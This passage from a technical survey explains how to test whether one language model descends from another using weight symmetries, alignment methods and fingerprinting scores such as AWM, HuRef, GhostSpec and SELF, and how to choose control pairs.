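Lee and colleagues also described each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours. For most tokens, these weights were very similar across models. For some, the cosine between the two sets of weights was 0, which happens when the token has none of the same neighbours in both models. They suggest that these tokens may never have appeared in the training text, so their embeddings are still random. If so, the similar arrangement of common tokens across models comes from training.

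The study compared models only within families, where they share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Part of the similarity within the Llama family may also be inherited, because Llama 3.2 1B and 3B descend from Llama 3.1 8B. The four sizes of GPT-2 are probably better evidence of convergence, since each was presumably randomly initialized separately.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

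*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader claim that the weights of networks with the same architecture converge to a shared low-dimensional subspace, whatever their starting weights, task or data. If this were true of independently trained language models, similar weights would be weaker evidence of descent.

For each layer, one method stacks the weights of many models, subtracts the average, and finds the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. It then rebuilds individual models from only those directions and tests how well the rebuilt models work.

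One collection contained 500 LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) for Mistral-7B, and most of their variation lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer. Another contained about 500 vision transformers. Rebuilding five other vision transformers from 16 directions lowered their average accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%. The study also included 50 Llama 3 8B models and 177 GPT-2 models.

The main objection is that many of these models share a base. All 500 adapters modify the same Mistral model, and the Llama models are fine-tunes. The vision transformers and GPT-2 models came unfiltered from Hugging Face, where fine-tunes of a few popular models are common. These results show that fine-tunes of one base differ in only a few directions, which is not evidence that independently trained models converge. Kaushik and colleagues state that their theory does not prove universality, but Chen and colleagues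 cite the hypothesis as an established finding in their work on model ancestry.

The most relevant experiment used nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained from its own random start. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of them, each using directions found from the other eight. Average accuracy fell only from 81.00% to 77.91%.

This is less surprising than it sounds. A convolutional layer contains many small filters, called kernels, and the method pools the kernels from all the models to find common patterns. A 3 × 3 kernel has only nine numbers, so the patterns describe what a typical kernel looks like and contain no information about which unit uses it. Reordering a model's units would not change them. In addition, about half of a ResNet-50's weights are in 1 × 1 kernels, each a single number that one direction can always reproduce exactly.

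Another experiment, with ordinary weight matrices, used 20 small networks, each trained from scratch to generate one 3D shape. Rebuilding the models from shared directions raised the average error from 0.051 to 0.087, even though those directions kept 95% of the variation and came from a collection that included the model being rebuilt. None of the from-scratch experiments involved a language model.

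### Which similarities are expected and which are arbitrary

Similar training can explain why two models give similar answers, treat the same texts as alike or have similar layer curves, but not why the same numbered hidden unit, such as number 4,071, has the same role in both.

The order of the hidden units comes from the random initialization, not from the training data. If each of the 11,008 hidden units in a block of Llama 2 7B had exactly one counterpart in an independent model, on average only one unit would be in the same position as its counterpart. Zhu and colleagues note that the data could affect the order if, for example, the learning rate depended on a unit's position, but ordinary training doesn't do this.

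| Similarity | Expected without shared weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and next-token predictions | Yes | Both models learn from similar text |
| Which texts have similar activations | Yes | Similar text has similar statistics |
| Relative positions of common tokens' embeddings | Yes | Tokens occur together in similar ways |
| Layer-by-layer size of the weights | Yes, with similar recipes | Design and optimizer settings shape the curve |
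| Order of the layers' functions | Yes | Each layer builds on the one before |
| Order of hidden units in an MLP | No | Every order is equally likely |
| Order of attention heads | No, if the design treats all heads alike | The model adds up the heads' outputs |
| Order of the residual stream's coordinates | No | The numbering is arbitrary |
| Embedding directions of tokens absent from training | No, for separate input embeddings | They come from the random start |

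An examiner should give far more weight to arbitrary similarities, even when they are numerically small. Independently trained models can have a CKA score of 0.9, but only a common origin explains a modest, consistent match in the order of thousands of hidden units.

### A possible counterexample from model averaging

The distinction would fail if independently trained models turned out to have matching weights. The closest results come from research on linear mode connectivity, which tests whether the weighted average of two models still works. For models with weights A and B, researchers measure the loss (prediction error) of (1 − λ)A + λB as λ goes from 0 to 1. The barrier is

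max over λ of [loss((1 − λ)A + λB) − (1 − λ)loss(A) − λ loss(B)]

A barrier near zero means that the averaged models work about as well as the originals.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, reached near-zero barriers for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions of parameters. The large vision transformers they averaged kept ImageNet accuracy above 69% at every λ. Independently trained transformers are evidently more compatible than comparing their raw weights suggests.

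However, both teams first had to align the models by reordering their hidden units and attention heads and rotating their residual streams. Li and Shen show that averaging without alignment leads to a large barrier. Reordering would have been unnecessary if the models' units had already been in the same order, so the results support the distinction between expected and arbitrary similarities. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) gives the same general rule that a straight low-loss path typically requires either alignment or a shared early part of training.

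A low barrier also doesn't mean that the aligned weights are nearly equal. Both teams adjusted the alignment specifically to make the averaged models work, and Li and Shen adjusted both models at once. Even then, alignment does not always remove the barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) cites a barrier of about 0.4 on BookCorpus, a collection of books, after alignment by Theus and colleagues. In the usual units of loss, a barrier of that size lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a third. Allowing a bend in the path between the models reduced the barrier to about 0.05.

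A low barrier between two large models is therefore good evidence of a common origin only if it is measured before the models are aligned. As with rotated embeddings, alignment makes independent models look more alike, so an examiner should run the same alignment on pairs known to be independent for comparison.

### Choosing control pairs

Control pairs are models that share no weights but have something else in common. They show how high a score can go without descent.

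| Control pair | What the models share | What a high score would reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, different seeds | Data, design and settings | The method responds to the training recipe | Two Pythia models of one size with different seeds |
| Same architecture, different developers | Design, and often some data | The method responds to the design or to common web text | Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B |
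| Same series, different sizes | Developer, tokenizer and most of the recipe | The method responds to a developer's habits | Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 2.8B |
| Teacher and distilled student | Outputs | The method responds to learned behaviour | A student with its own random start |

Pairs of models trained on the same data with different seeds are the strictest control, because everything except the random initialization can be identical. Such pairs are rare among large models, since each requires a second full training run, but Zhu and colleagues trained one pair of 7B OLMo-style models.

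Testing a score on several kinds of control shows what it measures. Trace, for example, gives same-series pairs higher scores than independent ones, so it responds to the training recipe as well as to descent. AWM gives both groups low scores. This is an advantage for detecting inherited weights, though Chen and colleagues count it as a weakness because they want to identify a model's developer.

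The controls should resemble the base model at least as closely as an independently trained suspect would. A test whose controls all had different designs from the base model would miss REEF's high score for OpenLLaMA. If the suspect shares the base model's design and has similar training data, a control with a different design is too easy to tell apart from the base model.

The examiner also has to check each control's history. For example, Llama 3.2 3B is not a valid same-series control for Llama 3.1 8B because it descends from that model. The distilled R1 models can't show how a method handles distillation alone, because they started from other models' trained weights. Controls may also be related to each other. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models, 12 from the Llama 2 family and nine that they describe as independently trained. The 12 Llama 2 models form 66 related pairs, but they count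 69 related pairs in total, so three pairs among the other nine must also be related.

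## Reordered and rescaled weights, and how to align two models

Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, renumbering a block's hidden units moves most of its weights to new places in the file but leaves every output the same. Such a change is called a symmetry of the network.

Symmetries can hide descent, because a derived model may store its inherited weights in a different arrangement from the base model's. An examiner can undo the rearrangement by aligning the two models, which means matching the units of one to the corresponding units of the other before comparing them.

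### A two-unit example

In a plain MLP with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, each row of the matrix W_in and each column of the matrix W_out belongs to one hidden unit. Swapping the two units therefore swaps the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out.

| | Rows of W_in | Rows of W_out | Rows of W_out·W_in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 2) | (3, 1), (0, 1) | (3, 2), (0, 2) |
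| Units swapped | (0, 2), (1, 0) | (1, 3), (1, 0) | (3, 2), (0, 2) |

Written as a single vector, W_in changes from (1, 0, 0, 2) to (0, 2, 1, 0). The dot product of these vectors is 0, so the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0, the value expected for unrelated weights. But with ReLU as the activation function, both versions of the network give the same output for every input. For example, both turn (1, 1) into (5, 2).

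The product W_out·W_in also stays the same after the swap, because it is a sum with one term for each hidden unit and the order of the terms doesn't matter. It is useful to an examiner only for this reason. It doesn't describe what the network computes, because it leaves out the activation function. For the input (1, −1), the network gives (3, 0), while the product gives (1, −2).

### The main symmetries of a transformer

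| Part of the model | Change that preserves the outputs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden units | Any reordering | The same order in all of the block's MLP matrices |
| MLP hidden units | A separate scale for each unit | ReLU, or the up and down projections of a gated MLP |
| Attention heads | Any reordering of whole heads | Heads that share keys and values stay together |
| Q and K within a head | Any invertible change of basis | With rotary encoding, only rotation and scaling within pairs of coordinates |
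| V and O within a head | Any invertible change of basis | The same change for heads that share values |
| Residual stream | Reordering, sign flips and a common scale | The same change throughout the model |
| Residual stream | Any rotation | RMSNorm without separate gains |

A model's nonlinear steps determine which transformations of its weights leave its output unchanged. Theus and colleagues arrange these transformations in a hierarchy. A function such as GELU, which acts on each number separately, allows only reordering. RMSNorm without gains allows any rotation, and a purely linear step allows any invertible matrix.

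*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that individual models can have further symmetries that depend on their particular weights. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the model's output.

### Why hidden units can move and change scale

Let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. If the activation function σ treats every unit alike, then σ(PUx) = Pσ(Ux), so reordering the columns of D in the same way restores the original output. Each block can have its own order, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out. The number of possible orderings across all 32 blocks of Llama 2 7B has about 1.27 million digits.

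Whether a unit can be rescaled without changing the model's output depends on the activation function. ReLU satisfies ReLU(cu) = c·ReLU(u) for any positive c, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. GELU, the smoother function used in GPT-2, doesn't have this property. For example, GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. Flipping a unit's sign without changing the output requires an odd function such as tanh, for which tanh(−u) = −tanh(u).

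A gated MLP allows rescaling whatever function its gate uses, because the up projection enters the calculation linearly:

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux) = (D/c)(σ(Gx) ⊙ cUx)

The factor c can be negative and can differ from unit to unit, but G cannot change. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) confirms that Llama-style models have this symmetry.

### Why attention heads have less freedom with rotary encoding

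An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary. In many current models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. The groups can then swap positions, but each query head has to stay in its group.

Each head also has internal freedom, which the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes. Without rotary encoding, the match between a query and a key depends on Q and K only through the product QᵀK. For any invertible matrix M,

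(MQ)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀK) = QᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀK = QᵀK

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. V and O have the same freedom, since (OM⁻¹)(MV) = OV. In a head with 128 coordinates, M contains 16,384 numbers, so two versions of the same head can look completely different.

Rotary encoding removes most of this freedom from Q and K. It splits the 128 coordinates into 64 pairs and rotates each pair at its own rate as the token's position changes. M must preserve the match at every distance between tokens, so it cannot mix pairs that rotate at different rates.

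*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) describes the remaining changes. Within each pair, Q and K can share a rotation, and one can be multiplied by a positive factor while the other is divided by the same factor. That leaves 64 angles and 64 scales in place of 16,384 numbers. *GaugeQuant* (2026) finds the same limit on rotations.

The older sinusoidal encoding has no such effect because it only adds a fixed vector to each input before attention, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) explains. Neither encoding restricts V and O, so Q and K are the better matrices for comparing models that someone may have rearranged.

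### Why the residual stream can rotate in some models

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which doesn't depend on their order or signs. A common scale factor cancels in the division, except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Reordering the coordinates, flipping their signs or rescaling them all by the same factor therefore preserves the outputs if the gains and the neighbouring matrices change to match.

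A rotation also preserves the root mean square, but it mixes coordinates that have different gains. Both Zeng et al. and Thakur and Khoury therefore conclude that general rotations do not preserve the outputs of standard models.

Li and Shen show that this is true only while the gains are separate. Multiplying the gains into the matrices that follow gives an exactly equivalent model without them, and its residual stream can then be rotated in any way. They credit the idea to earlier work on compressing models, so a derived model could be in this form even if nobody meant to hide its origin. Thakur and Khoury say they know of no widely deployed model without learned gains, but Li and Shen list OLMo-7B as having none.

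An examiner who finds no gains, or gains that all equal 1, should therefore also try fitting a rotation to the embeddings of shared tokens.

### The linear assignment problem

Thousands of hidden units have too many possible orders to try them all. Instead, the examiner calculates how similar each unit in model A is to each unit in model B, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This is a linear assignment problem, which can be solved much faster.

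| | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A, unit 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Taking the most similar pair first would match unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, for a total of 1.0. Matching each model's unit 1 with the other's unit 2 gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The Hungarian algorithm always finds the pairing with the highest total. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, which is manageable for a block with 11,008 units.

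In the two-unit example, the first row of the original W_in has a dot product of 1 with the second row of the swapped W_in, and the original second row has a dot product of 4 with the swapped first row. The other two dot products are 0, so the best pairing undoes the swap and restores the cosine to 1.

If two gated MLPs have the same residual coordinates, an examiner can compare unit i of one with unit j of the other by adding three dot products:

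S_ij = G_i·G′_j + U_i·U′_j + D_i·D′_j

G_i and U_i are rows, D_i is a column, and the primes mark the second model. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of its two vectors removes the effect of any positive rescaling.

Because the algorithm looks for the best match, it finds some agreement even between blocks of random numbers. For two such blocks the size of Llama 2 7B's, it would raise the expected cosine from 0 to about 0.03. This is far too low to mistake for light fine-tuning, but it is hundreds of times the usual variation in their cosine before matching.

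### Git Re-Basin

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) used assignment to combine networks trained from different random starts. One of its methods, activation matching, pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. Another, weight matching, uses only the weights and needs no data. A third learns the order of the units through further training, which gives slightly better results but takes much longer.

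Weight matching is difficult in an ordinary deep network because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so reordering one layer changes the comparison for its neighbour. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm reorders one layer at a time with the others held fixed, and stops when reordering any single layer no longer improves the match. It usually takes seconds to a few minutes, but the result may not be the best possible.

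The problem is easier for the MLPs in a transformer, because the residual stream separates them. Once the stream's coordinates match in the two models, each MLP is a separate assignment problem that can be solved exactly.

With this alignment, the team averaged the weights of independently trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small image collections, without any rise in loss, though CIFAR-10 required wide networks. On the much larger ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier (the rise in loss along the path between two models) by 67%. The team found no barrier-free path between models early in training, and constructed an artificial pair of networks that no reordering can connect without a barrier.

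Thakur and Khoury tested the alignment as a way to detect descent, after extending it to undo rescaling as well. They rearranged the derived models in their set of 52 pairs of small MLPs and measured the AUROC of several methods:

| Change to the derived models | Git Re-Basin alignment | Raw cosine | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units reordered | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Hidden units strongly rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
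| Both | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

An AUROC of 0 means every related pair scored lower than every unrelated pair. Alignment still separated the pairs perfectly when the derived models were trained for five more epochs after the rearrangement. It also worked on reordered GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters, taking 388 milliseconds per pair. The paper's own score, which requires no alignment, took 5 milliseconds.

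### How similar independent networks become after alignment

If reordering can make independent networks compatible, it might also make their weights match, and alignment would then produce false evidence of descent. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured how much closer the weights actually get. They aligned pairs of networks that differed in their random seeds:

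| Network and data | Reduction in distance | Barrier at the midpoint | Approximate cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| MLP, MNIST | 20.3% | −0.03 | 0.36 |

The last column is an estimate. If two weight vectors have equal length and start at right angles, reducing the distance between them by a fraction f gives a cosine of 1 − (1 − f)². The negative barriers mean that the averaged network had a lower loss than the originals.

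Networks can therefore be compatible while most of their weights differ. Light fine-tunes, with cosines above 0.99, are still easy to distinguish. The values for the small MLPs suggest caution in harder cases, because further training that changes the weights by twice their original size leaves a cosine of only 0.45.

Ito and colleagues attribute the compatibility to a few dominant directions. They trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds and found that the singular values in the hidden layers were nearly identical. Reordering cannot change singular values, but it can align the directions with the largest ones, which contribute most to a layer's output. The similar singular values also support, at small scale, the suspicion that scores based on standard deviations or singular values reflect the training recipe, whether or not models share weights.

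Weight matching helps even less with independently trained language models. Li and Shen paired models from the Pythia series, one trained on the original text collection and the other on a version without duplicates. After weight matching, the barrier rose from 4.60 to 4.75 for the models with 1 billion parameters and from 4.99 to 5.65 for those with 410 million.

The barriers fell to 0.23 and 0.37 only after Li and Shen tuned the alignment on text from WikiText. That tuning probably makes the models look more compatible than they are. A nine-to-one mixture of the 6.9-billion-parameter pair had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 9.7 on WikiText, while both original models scored about 13, presumably because the alignment had adapted to that kind of writing.

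On SciQ, a set of science questions, the average of the two 1-billion-parameter models answered 64% correctly, while one of the original models answered 84% correctly. None of this suggests that aligning independent language models by their weights alone would make them look like a base model and its descendant.

### How AWM works

AWM, which Zeng and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses the embeddings to align two models and then compares their attention weights:

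1. Pair up the columns of the two embedding matrices over the tokens in both vocabularies, and correct their signs, as in the earlier comparison of embeddings.
2. Apply the same order and signs to the columns of one model's Q and K matrices in every layer. Compare each matrix with its counterpart in the other model, using unbiased CKA, which ignores rotation and overall scale.
3. Average the absolute values of these scores over Q, K and all layers.

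When two models have different numbers of layers, AWM scores every layer of one against every layer of the other, then solves another assignment problem to pair the layers.

The second step uses CKA with residual coordinates in place of the texts it needs when comparing activations. The score is high if coordinates whose columns resemble each other in one model's query or key matrix also have columns that resemble each other in the other model's. Reordering the heads or rotating the coordinates inside them doesn't change the score, so AWM doesn't need to work out either change.

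The embeddings fix the order of the residual coordinates, and there is no reason to expect independent models to share that order throughout their attention layers. OpenLLaMA, for example, scores 94.8 against Llama 2 7B on REEF but only 0.7 on AWM.

CKA needs the correction for bias because the ordinary version would give two random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices a score of about 0.5. When Zeng and colleagues used the ordinary version instead of the unbiased one, the average distance between fine-tuned models and unrelated pairs fell from 356 standard deviations to 18.

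AWM needs only about 100 shared tokens. With that many, the cosine between unrelated columns has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the best of 4,000 wrong matches would reach nearly 0.4. The correct match in a lightly trained descendant has a cosine close to 1, so it is still easy to identify.

Zeng and colleagues also compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with altered copies of themselves. They tested reordering, sign flips, scaling by a common factor and rotations within the attention heads, and every copy scored 100%. A full comparison takes less than 30 seconds on an Nvidia 3090, a gaming graphics card.

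### AWM's results on 150 pairs

The table compares AWM with the other methods on the same 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs as before.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Aligned Q and K matrices | 1.000 | 100% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weight matrices | 0.957 | 87% |
| Standard-deviation curves | Spread of the weights in each layer | 0.957 | 75% |
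| Raw cosine | Weights in their original order | 0.860 | 43% |
| REEF | Internal activations | 0.778 | 30% |

AWM's average score for unrelated pairs is 0.49% for the 7B models and 0.26% for the 13B models. Its highest score for an unrelated pair is 1.5%, between two versions of OpenLLaMA. HuRef's averages are 3.56% and 2.17%, and its highest is 12%. Fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, such as Vicuna and WizardMath, score above 99.9% on AWM.

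The closest scores in the two groups are much nearer to each other than these figures suggest. The lowest-scoring descendant, the pruned Llama 3.2 1B, is 12.1 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair, which corresponds to a score of about 3.8%. This is only two and a half times the highest unrelated score, so AWM would no longer separate the groups perfectly if an independent pair outside the 90 tested scored a few percentage points higher than those did.

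Unrelated models also score higher than chance would produce. For random matrices the size of those in Llama 2 7B, the average absolute score would be about 0.03%. As with the raw cosine, the baseline therefore has to come from real independent models.

The test lacks the strictest control, a pair of models that differ only in their seeds. The two OpenLLaMA versions, which have the same developers and similar designs, are probably the closest substitute. Their score of 1.5% is weak evidence that a shared recipe might raise the score slightly, since it comes from a single pair. A large effect is unlikely because weight matching worked poorly on Pythia.

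### What AWM assumes

AWM relies on the embeddings to find the order of the residual coordinates. If a developer has replaced the embeddings or trained them from scratch, the matching step may produce a meaningless order and therefore a low score, even when the attention layers still come from the base model. Most derived models keep their base model's coordinates as they are, so an examiner can check for this failure by also calculating the score without reordering.

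AWM uses only the embeddings and the Q and K matrices, so it would miss, for example, a model that inherited only MLPs. Its alignment also assumes that the residual stream differs only by reordering, sign flips and a common scale, so a rotated stream would require a different alignment first.

The analysis behind AWM assumes that rotation is the only change rotary encoding allows within Q and K, but each pair of coordinates can also have its own scale. CKA ignores a scale shared by the whole matrix, but separate scales change how much each head contributes to the score. Small differences in scale lower the score only modestly. If half the heads had twice their original scale, and all heads originally contributed equally and independently, an exact copy would still score about 0.86. Rescaling each pair of rows in Q to the same combined length in both models, and doing the same for K, would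 remove the effect.

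## Scores that reordering and rescaling cannot change

AWM has to work out the order of the residual coordinates before it can compare two models. An examiner can avoid much of this work by calculating a quantity from each model's weights that does not change when the units are reordered or rescaled. The calculation usually starts with the product of two matrices.

### Why a product cancels a rearrangement

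As in the two-unit example, the product DU of an MLP's down and up projections doesn't depend on how its hidden units are arranged. If a matrix C reorders or rescales the units, it cancels out:

(DC⁻¹)(CU) = DU

The products OV and QᵀK cancel changes inside an attention head in the same way. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that, for a given attention pattern, the output depends on V and O only through their product. Multiplying a layer's full matrices sums the products of all its heads, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the heads either.

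The product DU still depends on the residual coordinates. If a matrix P reorders them, DU becomes P(DU)Pᵀ, which has the same entries in different rows and columns. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle this dependence.

Ordinary training is unlikely to rearrange a model's weights. Zhang and Goldstein note that the loss is the same for all versions of a model related by a symmetry, so the gradient never pushes the weights from one version toward another. This argument is exact only for idealized optimizers, and not for AdamW, because AdamW scales each weight's update separately. An invariant score is therefore most useful when a person or a conversion tool has rearranged the weights. In other cases, it may discard evidence that a direct comparison would use.

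### HuRef

HuRef removes the residual coordinates by multiplying each product by token embeddings on both sides. Let E be a matrix with one row for each selected token. HuRef calculates three invariant terms for each layer it uses:

E QᵀK Eᵀ, E OV Eᵀ and E DU Eᵀ

If P reorders the residual coordinates, E becomes EPᵀ and QᵀK becomes P QᵀK Pᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, P disappears:

(EPᵀ)(P QᵀK Pᵀ)(PEᵀ) = E QᵀK Eᵀ

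The rows and columns of each term now correspond to tokens. For example, an entry of the first term measures how well one token's embedding, used as a query, matches another's, used as a key. The invariant-term cosine similarity (ICS) is the cosine between two models' terms.

Zeng and colleagues compared the first LLaMA-7B with ten descendants and four independent models. Eight descendants have an ICS above 0.99, and the independent models score at most 0.03. The other two descendants, Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca, score 0.936 and 0.914, although their raw weight cosines are above 0.995. One reason is that changes add up when matrices are multiplied. If each factor changes at random, the cosine of the product is roughly the product of the factors' cosines, so four factors with a cosine of 0.98 give about 0.92. The embeddings also appear twice in each product, and they probably changed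 most in these two models, which were trained on Chinese text with an enlarged vocabulary.

HuRef's results on the 150 pairs, where its overall AUROC is 0.957, depend strongly on how the developer changed the base model:

| Change to the base model | AUROC | Found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.000 | 100% |
| Adding images, audio or video | 1.000 | 100% |
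| Upcycling | 0.999 | 90% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.879 | 50% |
| Pruning | 0.866 | 80% |

HuRef misses eight of the 60 descendants at this threshold. They include Qwen2.5-Coder and the pruned 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, whose scores are within one standard deviation of the average for unrelated pairs.

Unrelated pairs score higher on HuRef than on AWM, and the highest-scoring pair is Llama 2 7B and MPT-7B. This may be because HuRef's terms describe relations between tokens, which independent models can learn from similar text.

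HuRef's score also depends on which tokens are chosen. Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, manipulated the score by choosing HuRef's inputs, so an accuser could make an independent model look derived. An examiner should therefore fix the rule for selecting tokens before looking at either model. HuRef can also miss a derived model, since Zhu and colleagues show that some changes defeat its invariants while preserving the model's outputs.

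HuRef was originally designed to let developers prove ancestry without publishing their weights. Publishing the invariant terms instead can reveal the model's width through their rank (the number of independent directions they contain). HuRef therefore converts the terms into a picture of a dog, so that related models produce similar dogs. In a study, 72 participants judged these pictures with 94.74% accuracy. However, Zeng and colleagues report that the image generator sometimes produces similar dogs for dissimilar models, so an examiner who has the weights should use the ICS directly.

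### GhostSpec

In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose GhostSpec, which needs neither tokens nor embeddings. It computes the singular values of QᵀK and OV in every layer. Reordering or rotating the residual coordinates multiplies each of these matrix products by a rotation on both sides, which leaves its singular values unchanged.

To compare two models, GhostSpec follows four steps:

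1. For each pair of layers, one from each model, keep only the largest singular values of each product. The number kept is the smaller of the two effective ranks.
2. Rescale each list to run from 0 to 1, calculate the mean squared difference between the two lists, and average the results for QᵀK and OV.
3. Match every layer of the shallower model to a layer of the deeper one, in order, with a penalty for each layer skipped between matches. Choose the matching with the lowest total cost.
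4. Average the differences over the matched layers to get a distance δ, and convert it to a score.

Effective rank estimates how many singular values make a substantial contribution. The usual definition divides the singular values by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then calculates

effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Four equal values have an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective rank of about 2.6. Wang and colleagues discard the small singular values because earlier research found that fine-tuning mainly affects them.

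The final score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(k(δ − τ)))

where τ is the distance that gives a score of 0.5 and k controls how sharply the score falls around it. Because of this formula, even an exact copy scores slightly below 1. Reordered and rescaled copies of Llama 2 7B both score 0.976. Llemma scores 0.953, and a pruned descendant with 1.3 billion parameters scores 0.889. Among unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.000, but OPT-6.7B scores 0.5025, just above the midpoint.

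On 55 pairs, GhostSpec's best F1 score is 0.9867. F1 combines missed descendants and false positives into one number:

F1 = 2 × descendants found / (2 × descendants found + false positives + descendants missed)

The F1 scores that Wang and colleagues report for GhostSpec and its competitors are possible only if 38 of the 55 pairs were related and 17 were unrelated. GhostSpec would then have identified 37 of the 38 related pairs with no false positives. But this result uses the threshold that works best on these same pairs, and even with no false positives among 17 unrelated pairs, the true false positive rate could still be about 16%.

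A second version, GhostSpec-corr, averages each list of singular values and compares how the averages change from layer to layer. Its best F1 score is slightly lower, at 0.973. Like the standard-deviation curves, it reduces each layer to very few numbers, so it may have similar trouble with independent models built in similar ways.

### What a spectrum discards

The product QᵀK in a layer of Llama 2 7B has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input, but not which directions it stretches or where it sends them. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 2) has the same singular values, 3 and 2, as the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (3, 0), but the first turns (1, 0) into (3, 0) and the second turns it into (0, 3).

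Scores that compare only singular values discard the directions of the singular vectors. Those directions depend on the arbitrary order of the residual coordinates, so they are some of the best evidence of descent. Singular values can match without shared weights, as they did in Ito and colleagues' small networks.

Thakur and Khoury's GPT-2-style models all share a design and training data. Comparing their singular values gives an AUROC of only 0.73, while the raw weight cosine separates the same pairs perfectly. This suggests that GhostSpec could do worse on closely matched models, although it doesn't test GhostSpec itself, which uses products of weight matrices and discards the small singular values. Wang and colleagues describe the unrelated models in their first experiment as architecturally distinct, which makes them easier to tell apart.

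### SELF

SELF, Zhang and Zheng's method, recovers some of the lost information by using eigenvalues as well as singular values. A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales vectors that stay on the same line. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 2, while the one with rows (0, 2) and (3, 0) has eigenvalues of about 2.45 and −2.45. Both matrices have singular values 3 and 2, so only the eigenvalues distinguish them.

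SELF takes the eigenvalues from the product in the opposite order, VO instead of OV. If V becomes MV and O becomes OM⁻¹, the product becomes M(VO)M⁻¹. The eigenvalues are the numbers λ that make a certain determinant zero, and M cancels out of it:

det(M(VO)M⁻¹ − λI) = det(M) · det(VO − λI) · det(M⁻¹) = det(VO − λI)

Reordering the residual coordinates does not change VO, because the changes to V and O cancel in the product. The same argument applies to QKᵀ. In models whose query heads share keys and values, SELF repeats the shared rows of K and V so that the matrices have matching sizes.

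For each of the first eight layers, SELF keeps the 256 largest singular values of QᵀK and of OV, and the 256 largest eigenvalues of QKᵀ and of VO. This gives a fingerprint of 8,192 numbers. The singular values are stable under small changes, because adding a matrix Δ can't move any of them by more than Δ's largest singular value. The bound for eigenvalues is weaker because it includes an extra factor that can be very large for some matrices.

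A small neural network then turns the fingerprint into a score. Zhang and Zheng train a separate network for each base model, on fingerprints from the base, one fine-tune and three unrelated models. To get more training examples, they alter the models' attention weights by adding noise, deleting rows and columns, or setting random entries to zero.

All 15 tested descendants of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B have SELF scores above 0.96, and all 20 comparisons with unrelated models score below 0.30. Code Llama has the lowest descendant score, 0.964. The score works more like a yes-or-no answer than a measure of closeness, because eight of the descendants score exactly 0.9950 and six of the unrelated comparisons score exactly 0.0050.

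SELF also recognized Llama 2 7B after pruning had removed a quarter of the model. The score stayed above 0.9, even though the pruned model predicted text worse than an older and much simpler type of language model.

SELF's weakness is that a boundary learned from five models may not hold for others. None of the unrelated models in the test comes from the same series as the base it is compared with, so the test doesn't show whether SELF would wrongly link models that share a recipe but not weights. One of them, Baichuan2-7B, does have the same layer sizes as Llama 2 7B, and it scores 0.19 against that model. Zhang and Zheng present SELF as resistant to false accusations because it uses no input text, but the owner of the base model trains the network, so the choice of training examples could still influence the verdict. A neutral examiner should choose the examples and train the network.

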